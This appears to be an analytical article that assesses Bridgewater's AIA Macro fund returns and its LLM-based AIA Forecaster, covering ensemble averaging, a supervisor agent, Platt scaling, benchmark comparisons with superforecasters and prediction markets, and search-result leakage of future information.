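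The AIA fund was slightly behind its peers in 2025. The average macro fund had gained 14.96% by the end of November, according to Goldman Sachs figures that Sen cites.

It has done better against them in 2026. Institutional Investor's *Macro's Old Guard Is Running in Place*, from November 2026, gives returns for several well-known macro funds after a bad October. Removing that month's losses gives rough returns through the end of September: about 25% for Kirkoswald, 20% for Haidar Jupiter, 14% for Rokos, 2% for Tudor and -2% for Caxton Global. The AIA fund's 16.4% would have put it third among these six.

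The AIA fund's public record also ends there. In October, Kirkoswald lost 6.4%, Rokos nearly 5% and Haidar Jupiter 11.5%, but the AIA fund's result for that month is not public. Hedgeweek's *Point72, Millennium and Citadel post gains amid November market selloff*, published on December 3, covers other large hedge funds but not Bridgewater's.

Evidence on other funds run by machine learning is thin. Kumar's list of 2025 returns includes several from firms known for quantitative investing, which means trading on statistical models:

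| Fund | Return in 2025 |
|---|---|
| D.E. Shaw Oculus | 28.2% |
| AQR Adaptive | 24.4% |
| AQR Apex | 19.6% |
| D.E. Shaw Composite | 18.5% |
| AQR Delphi | 16.8% |
| Bridgewater AIA | 11% |
| Winton | 7.4% |

The AIA fund is near the bottom, but this is only a rough comparison. Quantitative firms have used statistical models for decades, and outsiders don't know how much each fund now depends on machine learning. Several of these funds trade individual shares, where there is far more data than in macro investing. The funds may also take quite different amounts of risk.

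AIEQ, an exchange-traded fund, has a fully public record. It began choosing American shares with the help of IBM's Watson in October 2017 and trailed the S&P 500 by a wide margin over its first seven years. Private funds that fail tend to close quietly, so the ones that newspapers list are likely to have done better than the whole group.

### How much under three years can prove

Whether the AIA fund's profits could be luck depends on its Sharpe ratio and the length of its record. The uncertainty in an average return is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years, and dividing the average by that uncertainty gives the t-statistic:

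t = average excess return ÷ (volatility ÷ √years) = Sharpe ratio × √years

A Sharpe ratio of 1 would be very good for a macro fund. Over 2.8 years it gives a t-statistic of 1 × √2.8, or about 1.7, which is below the usual threshold of 2 for statistical significance. A fund with no skill would do at least that well about one time in 20. If a firm tried ten worthless strategies, the chance that at least one would look this good is more than one in three, and the firm would naturally open that one to clients.

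The AIA fund's ratio is probably lower. If Treasury bills averaged 4.5% a year over the period, the fund beat them by about 8.7 points a year. With a volatility of 15%, its Sharpe ratio is 8.7 ÷ 15 = 0.58 and its t-statistic is about 1. A fund without skill would do at least this well about one time in six. The results are consistent with a true long-run return anywhere from about 9 points a year below bills to 26 points above them.

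These figures depend on the guess that "15" is the fund's volatility. If its actual volatility has been much lower, say 8% a year, the Sharpe ratio would be about 1.1 and the t-statistic 1.8, which would be decent evidence of skill. The record is also still unsettled. One good quarter raised the fund's annualized return since inception from 11.3% at the end of June 2026 to 13.2% three months later.

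A longer record would also test everything around the AI, including the people who manage risk and the software that carries out the trades. Bridgewater says in its brochure that programming mistakes happen periodically, and that it generally doesn't expect to tell clients about the hardware and software errors it finds. A client might therefore never learn that a profit or loss came from a bug.

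If the fund keeps a Sharpe ratio of 0.58, its t-statistic will reach 2 after about 12 years, near the end of 2035. By then the lab will presumably have replaced most of the system that earned the early returns.

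## How the AIA Forecaster produces a probability

The AIA Forecaster takes a yes-or-no question about the future and returns the probability that the answer will be yes. Ten copies of a language model research the question separately, another copy tries to settle their disagreements, and a formula then moves the result away from 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, November 2025) describes the system. Lozinski, Linsky and Sekhon are among its 14 authors.

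Separating skill from luck in the AIA Macro fund's returns will take many years, but the lab can score hundreds of forecasts at once. It can also remove one part of the Forecaster at a time and see how much the score changes.

### Judgmental forecasting

Judgmental forecasting means reaching a probability by reasoning from news, reports and experience, while statistical forecasting fits a mathematical model to past data. Alur and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to know whether a property will rise in value next year. A statistical model can use recent sales of similar properties. A news report that a nearby building has started to tilt is clearly bad for the price, but it is hard to turn into numbers.

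Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that judgment is most useful when data are too scarce for a statistical model or miss something important.

The Forecaster handles only questions of the form "Will X happen by a certain date?" It does not estimate quantities, such as the next inflation figure, or answer conditional questions, such as how popular a president would be if a recession began.

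### The Brier score

The lab measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%. A forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than always answering 50%. In general, if the true probability is q, the expected score is

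(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is luck that no forecaster can remove. The first is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability.

Alur and colleagues tested the Forecaster's parts mainly on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. The questions come from datasets, such as economic statistics, and from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. On a test of this size, small differences in score mean little. A single 95% forecast that turns out wrong instead of right raises the average score by 0.9 ÷ 498, or about 0.0018.

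### Ten agents that choose their own searches

One of the questions was whether an index of American corporate bonds would have a higher total return on August 20, 2024 than on July 21. To answer it, the Forecaster starts ten agents, all running OpenAI's o3 model. Each chooses a search, reads the results and uses them to choose the next one. An agent might look up how often the index rises in a month, find that traders expect an interest rate cut in September, and then search for recent remarks by Federal Reserve officials. Each agent finishes with a written argument and a probability.

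Alur and colleagues published part of the model's reasoning on this question. The index had risen in about 61% of past months, and the interest that bonds pay made a rise slightly more likely. But the Federal Reserve might sound less willing to cut rates than traders hoped. The model gave a 60% probability of a rise, and the index did rise.

To test the value of search, the lab compared agents that chose their searches step by step against a simpler method, in which the model wrote three searches at the start and received all the results together. It tried both methods with two unnamed commercial search services. The scores below leave out the supervisor and the final scaling.

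| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Service B, three searches at the start | 0.1217 |
| Service B, agent-led | 0.1182 |
| Service A, three searches at the start | 0.1174 |
| Service A, agent-led | 0.1140 |

Letting the agents lead improved the score by about 0.0034 with either service, slightly less than the improvement of about 0.0043 from switching from service B to service A. Alur and colleagues think service A did better because it returned direct answers, while service B returned web pages with little relevant information. They also note that the best setup could search the lab's own collection of news, which may explain some of its advantage.

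*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a comparison over three tournament seasons in which no search service had a consistent advantage. Systems that used more sources did tend to score better.

Search matters more when a question depends on recent news. In August 2025 the lab ran the Forecaster on live prediction-market questions. On the 64 questions that closed soon afterward, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. A score that much worse than 0.25 means the model was often confident and wrong without search.

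On 76 prediction-market questions, search improved the score from 0.116 to 0.085 when agents could not see the market price and from 0.103 to 0.075 when they could. The gain shrank only from 0.031 to 0.028, which hardly supports Alur and colleagues' conclusion that seeing prices, which already reflect much of the news, strongly reduces the effect of search.

### Why averaging helps

The ten agents can reach quite different answers to the same question because one may miss an important article or rely too heavily on the wrong historical comparison. Averaging their forecasts reduces the effect of any one agent's mistake.

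Suppose two agents give 60% and 80%. If the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, but their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.36 and 0.64, an average of 0.50, and the mean forecast scores 0.49. The mean forecast is better by 0.01 either way.

This works because the Brier score is convex, which means that the penalty grows ever more steeply as a forecast moves away from the outcome. A bad forecast therefore costs more than an equally unusual good one saves. For several forecasts pᵢ with mean p̄,

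(p̄ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term is the variance of the forecasts, so averaging helps more when the agents disagree more.

On the 498 questions, a single forecast chosen at random scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. The difference, 0.0042, is the typical variance under the formula, so an agent's forecast usually differed from the mean by about √0.0042, or six to seven percentage points. The median scored 0.1138, about the same as the mean.

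Adding more agents soon brings little improvement. If their forecasts differ only by chance, using five agents removes 80% of the loss from random variation, and using ten removes 90%. On a separate set of prediction-market questions, the lab's score improved sharply up to five forecasts but only modestly from five to 15.

Averaging can't remove a mistake that most of the agents share. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives an example from a different forecasting system. The question was whether the reference website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the change. Five runs averaged 57%. One of them gave only 28% because it took into account that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw by hand. The site did not make the change in time, so the average had a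 Brier score of 0.32, compared with 0.08 for the 28% forecast (lower is better).

Alur and colleagues' ten agents all use the same model, and using different models may help with shared mistakes. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compares pairs of weaker models with single models whose forecasts were corrected with Platt scaling. The best corrected single model matched the best pair in only two of 16 comparisons.

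### The supervisor

The supervisor is another language-model agent, meant to correct errors that remain after averaging the forecasts. It reads the ten agents' arguments, identifies where they disagree and runs its own searches to find out which are right. On the bond question, some agents might think the index rises in 61% of months and others 70%, and the supervisor could look up the record. It then gives a new probability and rates its confidence in the direction of the change as high, medium or low.

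The new probability replaces the mean of the ten forecasts only if the confidence is high. Otherwise the system keeps the mean, because it is hard to beat. Alur and colleagues found that language models give too much weight to unusual opinions when they combine forecasts, which brings back the random error that averaging had removed. A supervisor can improve on the mean if it has found a decisive fact, but it will probably make the forecast worse if it merely prefers some arguments to others.

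The lab's tests of three kinds of supervisor fit this explanation:

- A supervisor that had to pick the best of the ten forecasts scored 0.1191. In the same test, using a single forecast scored 0.1199, so the model was hardly better than chance at recognizing a good forecast.
- A supervisor that read the forecasts and wrote its own, without searching, scored 0.1168. This was better than a single forecast but worse than the simple mean's 0.1140.
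- The supervisor that searched scored 0.1125. On about a third of the questions, its final forecast was at least as accurate as the best three of the ten.

The gap between 0.1168 and 0.1125 is some evidence that searching makes a supervisor useful, but part of the gap may exist because the searching supervisor could fall back on the mean. Alur and colleagues do not describe the same safeguard for the supervisor that only read. With it, the reading supervisor would probably have scored closer to 0.1140. Alur and colleagues also do not report how often the searching supervisor was highly confident, or how its discarded answers would have scored.

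In preliminary tests on other ForecastBench questions, Murphy found that a similar supervisor did worse than the simple mean, but he did not publish the figures. His description does not mention a high-confidence rule, so he may not have tested the same method.

### Platt scaling

The last step corrects for hedging. Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, and they suspect this comes from training on people's ratings of the models' answers. Asking the models for more extreme probabilities made little difference, so the lab moves them further from 50% afterwards.

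One example is the question of whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-meter freestyle a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, and the model calculated a better than 99% chance that it would last through any given week. After allowing for upcoming races and unknown risks, the model answered 97%.

The correction uses log odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 70% has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The logarithm of the odds is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The Forecaster multiplies the log odds by √3, or about 1.73:

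log(p′/(1 − p′)) = √3 × log(p/(1 − p))

Here p′ is the corrected forecast. For a forecast of 70%, the log odds are 0.847. Multiplying by √3 gives 1.468, which corresponds to a probability of about 81%.

The change lowers the expected Brier score only if the true probability is closer to 81% than to 70%. The halfway point is about 76%, so scaling improves forecasts of 70% only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time. The same calculation gives a threshold for any forecast:

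| Forecast | After scaling | Scaling helps if such events happen more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 63% of the time |
| 70% | 81% | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% |
| 97% | 99.8% | 98.4% |

Forecasts below 50% move toward zero in the same way, so 30% becomes 19%.

Alur and colleagues also offer the bond question as an example of hedging, but it is a poor one. Scaling raises the 60% forecast to 67%, and because the index rose, the score improves from 0.16 to 0.11. But the index rises in only about 61% of months, below the 63% threshold. Unless there was good reason to think a rise was more likely than usual that month, 60% was a sensible forecast and the improvement was luck.

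Across the 498 questions, scaling improved the simple mean from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The largest gains came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%.

### Where the square root of 3 comes from

Ordinary Platt scaling sets the multiplier by fitting it to past forecasts and outcomes. The lab used a fixed number to avoid tuning the system to the test. The multiplier that worked best on these questions was 2.27, and choosing it afterwards would have inflated the score.

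The lab took √3 from a theoretical paper on a different problem. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) asked how to combine the estimates of experts who each know only part of the evidence. If several experts independently find reasons to expect strong economic growth, their combined evidence is stronger than the average of their estimates suggests. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore move the average further from the prior, which is the estimate someone would make without any of the experts' evidence. The factor by which they multiply the distance approaches √3 as the number of experts grows.

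Neyman and Roughgarden's rule multiplies the distance from the prior, whereas the Forecaster multiplies log odds and so always moves forecasts away from 50%. The two methods can therefore move a forecast in opposite directions. If an event normally happens 5% of the time and the agents' average forecast is 20%, their rule with a factor of √3 would raise the forecast to 5 + √3 × 15, or about 31%. The Forecaster would lower the 20% to 8%.

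Their theory therefore does not justify the Forecaster's formula, so the case for it has to rest on test results, which have been mixed since 2025. According to the Metaculus review, Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, a large gain by the standards of these tests. But Murphy found no clear benefit with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the lab's own later test, Yuan and colleagues applied the √3 formula to forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

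Newer models may hedge less. Another possible reason is that Yuan and colleagues scaled single forecasts, while the 2025 test scaled the mean of ten. A mean may need more correction, because averaging cautious forecasts with confident ones pulls the result toward the middle.

### What the supervisor adds to the final score

Alur and colleagues report a headline score of 0.1076 on the 498 questions for the complete Forecaster. They report the same score for scaling in their comparison of correction methods, where the uncorrected score is 0.1140. That uncorrected score matches the simple mean's, so averaging and scaling appear to reach the headline score without a supervisor.

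| Part | Score without it | Score with it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-led search | 0.1230 | 0.1140 | 0.0090 |
| Scaling of the mean | 0.1140 | 0.1076 | 0.0064 |
| Averaging of ten forecasts | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 0.0042 |
| Supervisor, before scaling | 0.1140 | 0.1125 | 0.0015 |

Alur and colleagues write that combining the supervisor with scaling produces more accurate forecasts, citing the comparison of correction methods, but no row in that table mentions the supervisor. The headline score may be that of the scaled mean, or the full system may have got the same score, in which case the supervisor's small advantage disappeared after scaling. The comparison may also have included the supervisor, with the starting point badly labelled in the table. If scaling had improved the supervisor's score of 0.1125 by as much as it improved the mean, the full system would have scored about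 0.106.

The supervisor's advantage before scaling is also uncertain. Alur and colleagues report two scores for using a single forecast, 0.1182 in the test of averaging and 0.1199 in the test of supervisors. That difference of 0.0017 between two measurements of the same method is larger than the supervisor's improvement of 0.0015. Single forecasts vary more than means of ten, so this does not prove that the improvement was luck, but one badly wrong forecast would erase it. Alur and colleagues report no test of the improvement's statistical significance.

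Outsiders can't easily settle this by rebuilding the system, because the lab has not named its search services or released its news collection. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, built a rough imitation for comparison. It had no live web search, and Wang warned that its accuracy doesn't indicate the original's. Bridgewater could settle the question by publishing the supervisor's score after scaling.

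### A trained model that combines forecasts

In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues published another way to combine forecasts, which also addresses the contradictions that can arise when each question is handled separately. For example, a forecaster might give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, even though anyone who wins by five points has also won by one. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the true chances are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast worse.

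Yuan and colleagues argue that the written reasoning can show which forecast to trust more. They used a language model to write several related questions for each of 1,587 test questions, and had a GPT-5.1 forecaster answer them all. They then trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise the probabilities in each group of answers using the reasoning behind them. The training penalized inaccurate forecasts, contradictions and large departures from the original forecasts.

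The Brier score improved from 0.1517 to 0.1375, and the measures of contradiction fell by 82% to 90%. Without the written reasoning, the score improved only to 0.1476. The related questions mattered much less for accuracy, since a version that instead read ten forecasts of the same question, with their reasoning, scored 0.1382.

That version worked much like the 2025 supervisor that only read, which had scored worse than the simple mean. This version beat the simple mean of ten forecasts, which scored 0.1417, so training may have taught the model to weigh arguments better. The evidence is weak, because even the full method's lead over the simple mean was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

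## How accurate the AIA Forecaster is

In tests on past questions, the AIA Forecaster was about as accurate as superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. It was probably less accurate than prediction market prices, but combining its forecasts with those prices was more accurate than using either alone. These results date from 2025. By late 2026, several other systems had roughly matched top human forecasters in live contests, where nobody knows the answers in advance.

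### Results on ForecastBench

ForecastBench's organizers collected answers to each question from an average of eight superforecasters and 49 members of the public. Alur and colleagues compared the Forecaster with each group's median answer. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better. The 76 market questions are part of the original 498.

| Forecaster | Original 498 questions | August 2025 version, 602 questions | 76 market questions |
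|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.1099 | 0.0753 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 | 0.1152 | 0.0740 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 0.1221 | 0.1262 | 0.1096 |
| Best earlier AI entry | 0.133 | 0.145 | 0.107 |
| Public | 0.1451 | 0.1510 | 0.1035 |
| Market price | – | – | 0.0965 |

The Forecaster's agents run on o3, so the gap of 0.0145 between the Forecaster and o3 on the original questions shows how much the lab's search, averaging and corrections add. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to luck (p = 0.0025).

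The lead over superforecasters came entirely from the 422 questions that ForecastBench generates from datasets. Scores on these questions, calculated by subtracting the market questions from the totals, were about 0.113 for the Forecaster and 0.118 for superforecasters. Language models may have an advantage here because the questions involve looking up records and working out how often something usually happens, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark.

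On the market questions, the Forecaster's score matches that of the version that could see market prices. Without those prices it scored 0.085, which still beat the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's data, reports that the superforecasters could see prices too. It also finds that only 57 market questions from that round had resolved by August 2026. Some of the lab's 76 were probably still open, so the lab may have scored those against later market prices instead of real outcomes.

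### What "indistinguishable" means

Alur and colleagues describe the Forecaster as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, based on a bootstrap test. They took the difference between the two scores on each question, shifted these differences to average zero, and drew 10,000 random samples from them. The p-value is the share of samples whose average difference was at least as large as the real one.

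For the 498 questions, the p-value was 0.15. If the two were equally accurate in the long run, the Forecaster would still lead by at least this much by chance in about 15% of such tests, so the result does not show that it is better. The 15% figure assumes a one-sided test, like the institute's own, because Alur and colleagues do not specify which kind they used.

The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the AIA Forecaster and superforecasters are equally accurate, because a test can be too small to detect a real difference. The AIA Forecaster's lead of 0.0034, with a p-value of 0.15, implies a standard error of about 0.0033. The 95% confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data, therefore runs from about 0.003 worse than superforecasters to 0.010 better. Even the bottom of that range is a small deficit compared with that of o3 alone, which was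 0.011 behind. This is fairly good evidence that the AIA Forecaster and superforecasters are about equally accurate on these questions. For the 76 market questions, the interval is more than twice as wide, from about 0.016 worse to 0.014 better.

The true uncertainty is larger, because the bootstrap treats every question as independent. ForecastBench has questions about the weather in several French cities, the ratings of several chess players and the prices of several shares, so a single heat wave or fall in the stock market can decide many answers at once. Alur and colleagues also note that their p-values leave out the randomness in the language model's answers.

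### MarketLiquid

The lab considered many ForecastBench questions irrelevant to economics or policy, so it built a second benchmark, MarketLiquid, from a prediction market it does not name. It used markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved between April 2 and May 23, 2025, and left out any that had been open for less than a week or had traded fewer than 5,000 contracts. If each winning contract paid $1, as is common, 5,000 contracts would have traded for less than $5,000 in total, so some of these markets may not have been very liquid.

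This left 322 markets. The lab asked about each at five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions. For a market open more than three months, the dates were 1, 7, 30, 60 and 90 days before it resolved. The Forecaster saw the official closing date but not the resolution date, so it could not tell how soon the market would resolve.

The market price scored 0.1106, the Forecaster 0.1258 and o3 alone 0.1324 (lower scores are better). The p-value for the market's lead over the Forecaster was 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

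Whether that p-value is right depends on how the lab handled the five questions about each market. They share one outcome, and if the Forecaster is too optimistic about an event one week, it will often be too optimistic the next. If the score differences within a market have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent questions by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × ρ

With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 1,610 questions contain only as much information as 537 independent ones. A p-value of 0.057 calculated without this correction should be about 0.18.

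Alur and colleagues describe resampling individual questions and do not mention grouping them by market. But the p-value looks too high for that method. With 1,610 independent questions, it would require the difference between the two scores to have a standard deviation of nearly 0.4, which is implausible when both scores average less than 0.13. With 322 independent markets, it would require a more believable 0.17. The lab may therefore have grouped the questions by market without saying so. Either way, the market was probably more accurate, but the test does not establish it.

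The lab also ran the system on MarketLiquid without its supervisor. This version scored 0.1242, slightly better than the complete Forecaster. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it is another reason to doubt that the supervisor helps.

### Combining forecasts with market prices

The Forecaster can still be useful where the market is more accurate, if its errors differ from the market's. To test this, Alur and colleagues looked for the weighted average of the two forecasts that gave the best Brier score on MarketLiquid. The best average put 33% of the weight on the Forecaster and 67% on the market. For example, if the Forecaster's estimate is 70% and the market's is 40%, the weighted average is about 50%.

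The blend scored 0.106, better than the market's 0.111. To avoid testing the blend on the data used to set its weights, the lab set the weights using all the questions but one, scored the blend on the remaining question, and repeated this for every question. The 95% confidence interval for the Forecaster's weight was 12% to 47%, which suggests that its predictions contained information the market's did not.

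The gain comes from the same mathematics as averaging the ten agents. For a weight w on the Forecaster,

blend's score = w × Forecaster's score + (1 − w) × market's score − w(1 − w) × D

where D is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. The first two terms come to 0.33 × 0.1258 + 0.67 × 0.1106 = 0.1156. For the blend to score 0.106, D must be about 0.044, so the Forecaster and the market typically disagreed by √0.044, or 21 percentage points. That is a lot of disagreement for two forecasters with such similar scores.

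On ForecastBench's 76 market questions, the best blend of the Forecaster and the market price gave the Forecaster 87% of the weight. It scored 0.079, worse than the Forecaster's 0.075 alone. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing on these questions. But the blend appears to use the version of the Forecaster that had already seen the price, and seeing it had improved the score from 0.085. That is probably why adding the price again didn't help.

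### Why this does not show a trading profit

The blend typically differs from the market price by about seven percentage points, a third of the disagreement. On a contract that pays $1, a trader who trusted the blend would expect to make about seven cents. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore transaction costs and margin requirements. A real trader would lose part of the seven cents to fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, and would have money tied up until the market resolved.

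The expected profits are also small. Someone who bought 1,000 contracts would expect to make $70 before costs, and in a market that has traded only a few thousand contracts, an order of that size would push up the price. The lab has not published a simulation of such trades. The AIA Macro fund trades in far larger markets, where many more people are paid to find mistakes in prices, so an advantage on a prediction market might not carry over.

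### Leaks from the future

Most of the questions in these tests already had answers when the lab ran the system, which creates a risk of foreknowledge bias. A forecaster that can search the web may find the answer, even if its language model did not learn it in training.

Alur and colleagues give the example of asking, as though it were July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. An agent searching for "Google stock price analysis" might come across an article mentioning that the price did reach $190 that December. Telling the search service to leave out anything published after July does not reliably prevent this, because it is hard to tell when a page was written or last changed.

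Most of the leaks the lab found came from pages that change after publication. When the lab asked about shares in the fashion company Tapestry with a cutoff of July 21, 2024, the search service returned a price from July 2025, from a live display on a financial website. A search about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi returned the current Wikipedia article, which showed that his rating had passed 2800 in December 2024. The lab blocked some of the worst pages, including several chess players' Wikipedia articles.

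### How well the lab detected leaks

The lab used another language model to flag search results that revealed later events. People then checked 502 of the results by hand:

| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 412 |

Alur and colleagues call this a high-recall detector, meaning one that catches most real cases. It caught 16 of 25 leaks, or 64%. They also say that unflagged results are reliable. Only 9 of 421 contained a leak, but mostly because leaks are rare. A detector that never flagged anything would have been right about 95% of all the results.

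The detector's true record is probably worse. It flagged 16% of the results that people checked but only 5% of the full set of 4,411, so the lab must have checked a disproportionate number of flagged results. This makes the detector's catch rate look too high. Applying the error rates separately to each group corrects for it:

- Among the 236 flagged results, 236 × 16/81 gives about 47 leaks.
- Among the 4,175 others, 4,175 × 9/421 gives about 89 leaks.

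By this estimate, the detector caught 47 of 136 leaks, or about a third. Leaks made up 3.1% of search results, nearly twice the 1.65% that Alur and colleagues report. The second figure is quite uncertain because it is based on only nine missed leaks.

The lab also checked how much the leaks affected the system's score on ForecastBench. Without the supervisor and the final scaling, the system scored 0.1159 in this test. It scored 0.1161 after the lab removed everything the detector flagged. In what Alur and colleagues call the worst case, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags, and the score rose to 0.1166.

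The actual worst case would be worse than this, because a single leak can reveal an answer and the check ignores leaks that the detector missed. The check also seems to have changed very few forecasts. A rise of 0.0007 across 498 questions totals 0.35, and replacing one perfect forecast with 50% adds 0.25. The rise could therefore come from replacing one or two perfect forecasts, or a handful of ordinary ones.

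A few leaks would be enough to erase the Forecaster's lead over superforecasters, which totals 1.7 Brier points across the 498 questions. Seven would do it if each leak turned a 50% forecast into a perfect one. The Forecaster would then be level with the superforecasters, so a few leaks would not refute the claim of parity.

### An open model that seemed to beat the market

The lab tried several language models in place of o3 on MarketLiquid. The best score, 0.1076, came from an open model by OpenAI with 120 billion parameters. It beat o3's 0.1242 in the same test and the market's 0.1106.

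Alur and colleagues found that 17% of this model's news searches had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions, and rejected the result. The amount of leakage evidently depends on how a model searches, so a check on one model is weak evidence about another. The published check on o3's scores also covers only ForecastBench. Undetected leaks could therefore account for some of the gain on MarketLiquid from blending the Forecaster with market prices.

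The risk that o3 remembers answers from its training is less of a worry, although Alur and colleagues give two different dates for the end of its knowledge. They give May 31, 2024 in the main text, citing OpenAI, and October 2023 in an appendix. Both dates are before the first ForecastBench questions, which the lab asked as of July 21, 2024, but the later one is only seven weeks before. Alur and colleagues also say that a single cutoff date is a simplification. The MarketLiquid questions start in January 2025, so o3 is less likely to have seen their answers in training, whichever date is right.

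### The live test

Asking about events that have not happened yet is the surest protection against leaks. The lab did this every night from August 15 to 21, 2025, choosing 250 questions at random from about 1,500 on open markets. The Forecaster could not see the market prices.

By August 26, 64 of the markets had closed. The Forecaster scored 0.1002 on them and the market price scored 0.1111. This is encouraging because leaks cannot explain it, but Alur and colleagues say the sample is too small to distinguish the two scores. If one 95% forecast had been wrong instead of right, the Forecaster's average would have risen by 0.9 ÷ 64 = 0.014, more than its lead. Markets that close within days may also be unusual, since many of their outcomes are already nearly certain.

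For the 1,750 forecasts on markets that were still open, the lab instead measured the squared distance from the market price. The average was 0.0522, or a typical gap of about 23 percentage points, close to the 21 points estimated above for MarketLiquid. Alur and colleagues treat closeness to the market as a sign of quality, which is reasonable when comparing the Forecaster with a version that could not search (0.0910). But a forecaster that copied the price would get a perfect score, so the measure can't show whether the Forecaster improves on the market. Many of these markets have presumably closed since, and scoring the forecasts against the outcomes would give a much larger live test, but the lab has not published one.

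### Where AI forecasting stands now

When the lab published its results in November 2025, superforecasters still led ForecastBench's public leaderboard. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up. The top AI entry, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

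These comparisons use forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Newer AI systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. It warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

There is also some doubt about what the market questions measure, because ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price, and a system could do well mainly by copying it. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in *Not So Fast* (2026) that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

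ForecastBench now scores forecasters from 0 to 100, where higher is better and an uninformed guess gets 50. Dominus calculated that, on August 11, 2026, a forecaster that repeated the market price shown to it would have scored 70.9 on market questions. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6. But of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of entries, which is needed because the best of 527 is likely to have been lucky. Without the correction, both Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were significantly better than the price. The uncorrected results are reasonable evidence that these two beat the price, because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis.

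Contests between people and AI systems on new questions avoid both the old human forecasts and the leaks. One is the Metaculus Cup, held each season. In spring 2026, an AI from the company Preseen came third behind two people, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reproduces the standings from August 20, near the end of the summer cup, when AI systems were first, fourth and fifth. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems finished in the top two places in September, the first time an AI had won. A cup has only about 50 questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins.

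Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The table shows the AI team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
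| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead was far too small to be significant (p = 0.935). However, four of the ten professionals beat every AI system, and professionals took six of the top ten places.

By November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) described ordinary questions as largely solved and listed conditional ones among the remaining challenges, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Investors need answers to questions like this, but the AIA Forecaster, at least as the lab described it in 2025, does not handle them.

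### The lab's place among other forecasters

Bridgewater has adjusted its claims somewhat. The 2025 report says the Forecaster "achieves" performance equal to that of superforecasters, while the firm's introduction to the lab now says it did so "at the time of launch". The same page still calls the Forecaster the first publicly documented AI system to match expert human forecasters verifiably and at scale.

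That claim to be first depends on the word "verifiably", because other researchers had already claimed that AI matched strong human forecasters. In its review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus says that one such result, from 2024, did not hold up on a different set of questions. Metaculus does not consider any of the claims conclusive, including Bridgewater's, because they rest mainly on past questions, but it thinks the lab tested its claim best. That seems right, since few developers publish their leak checks, investigate a suspiciously good result and also run a live test.

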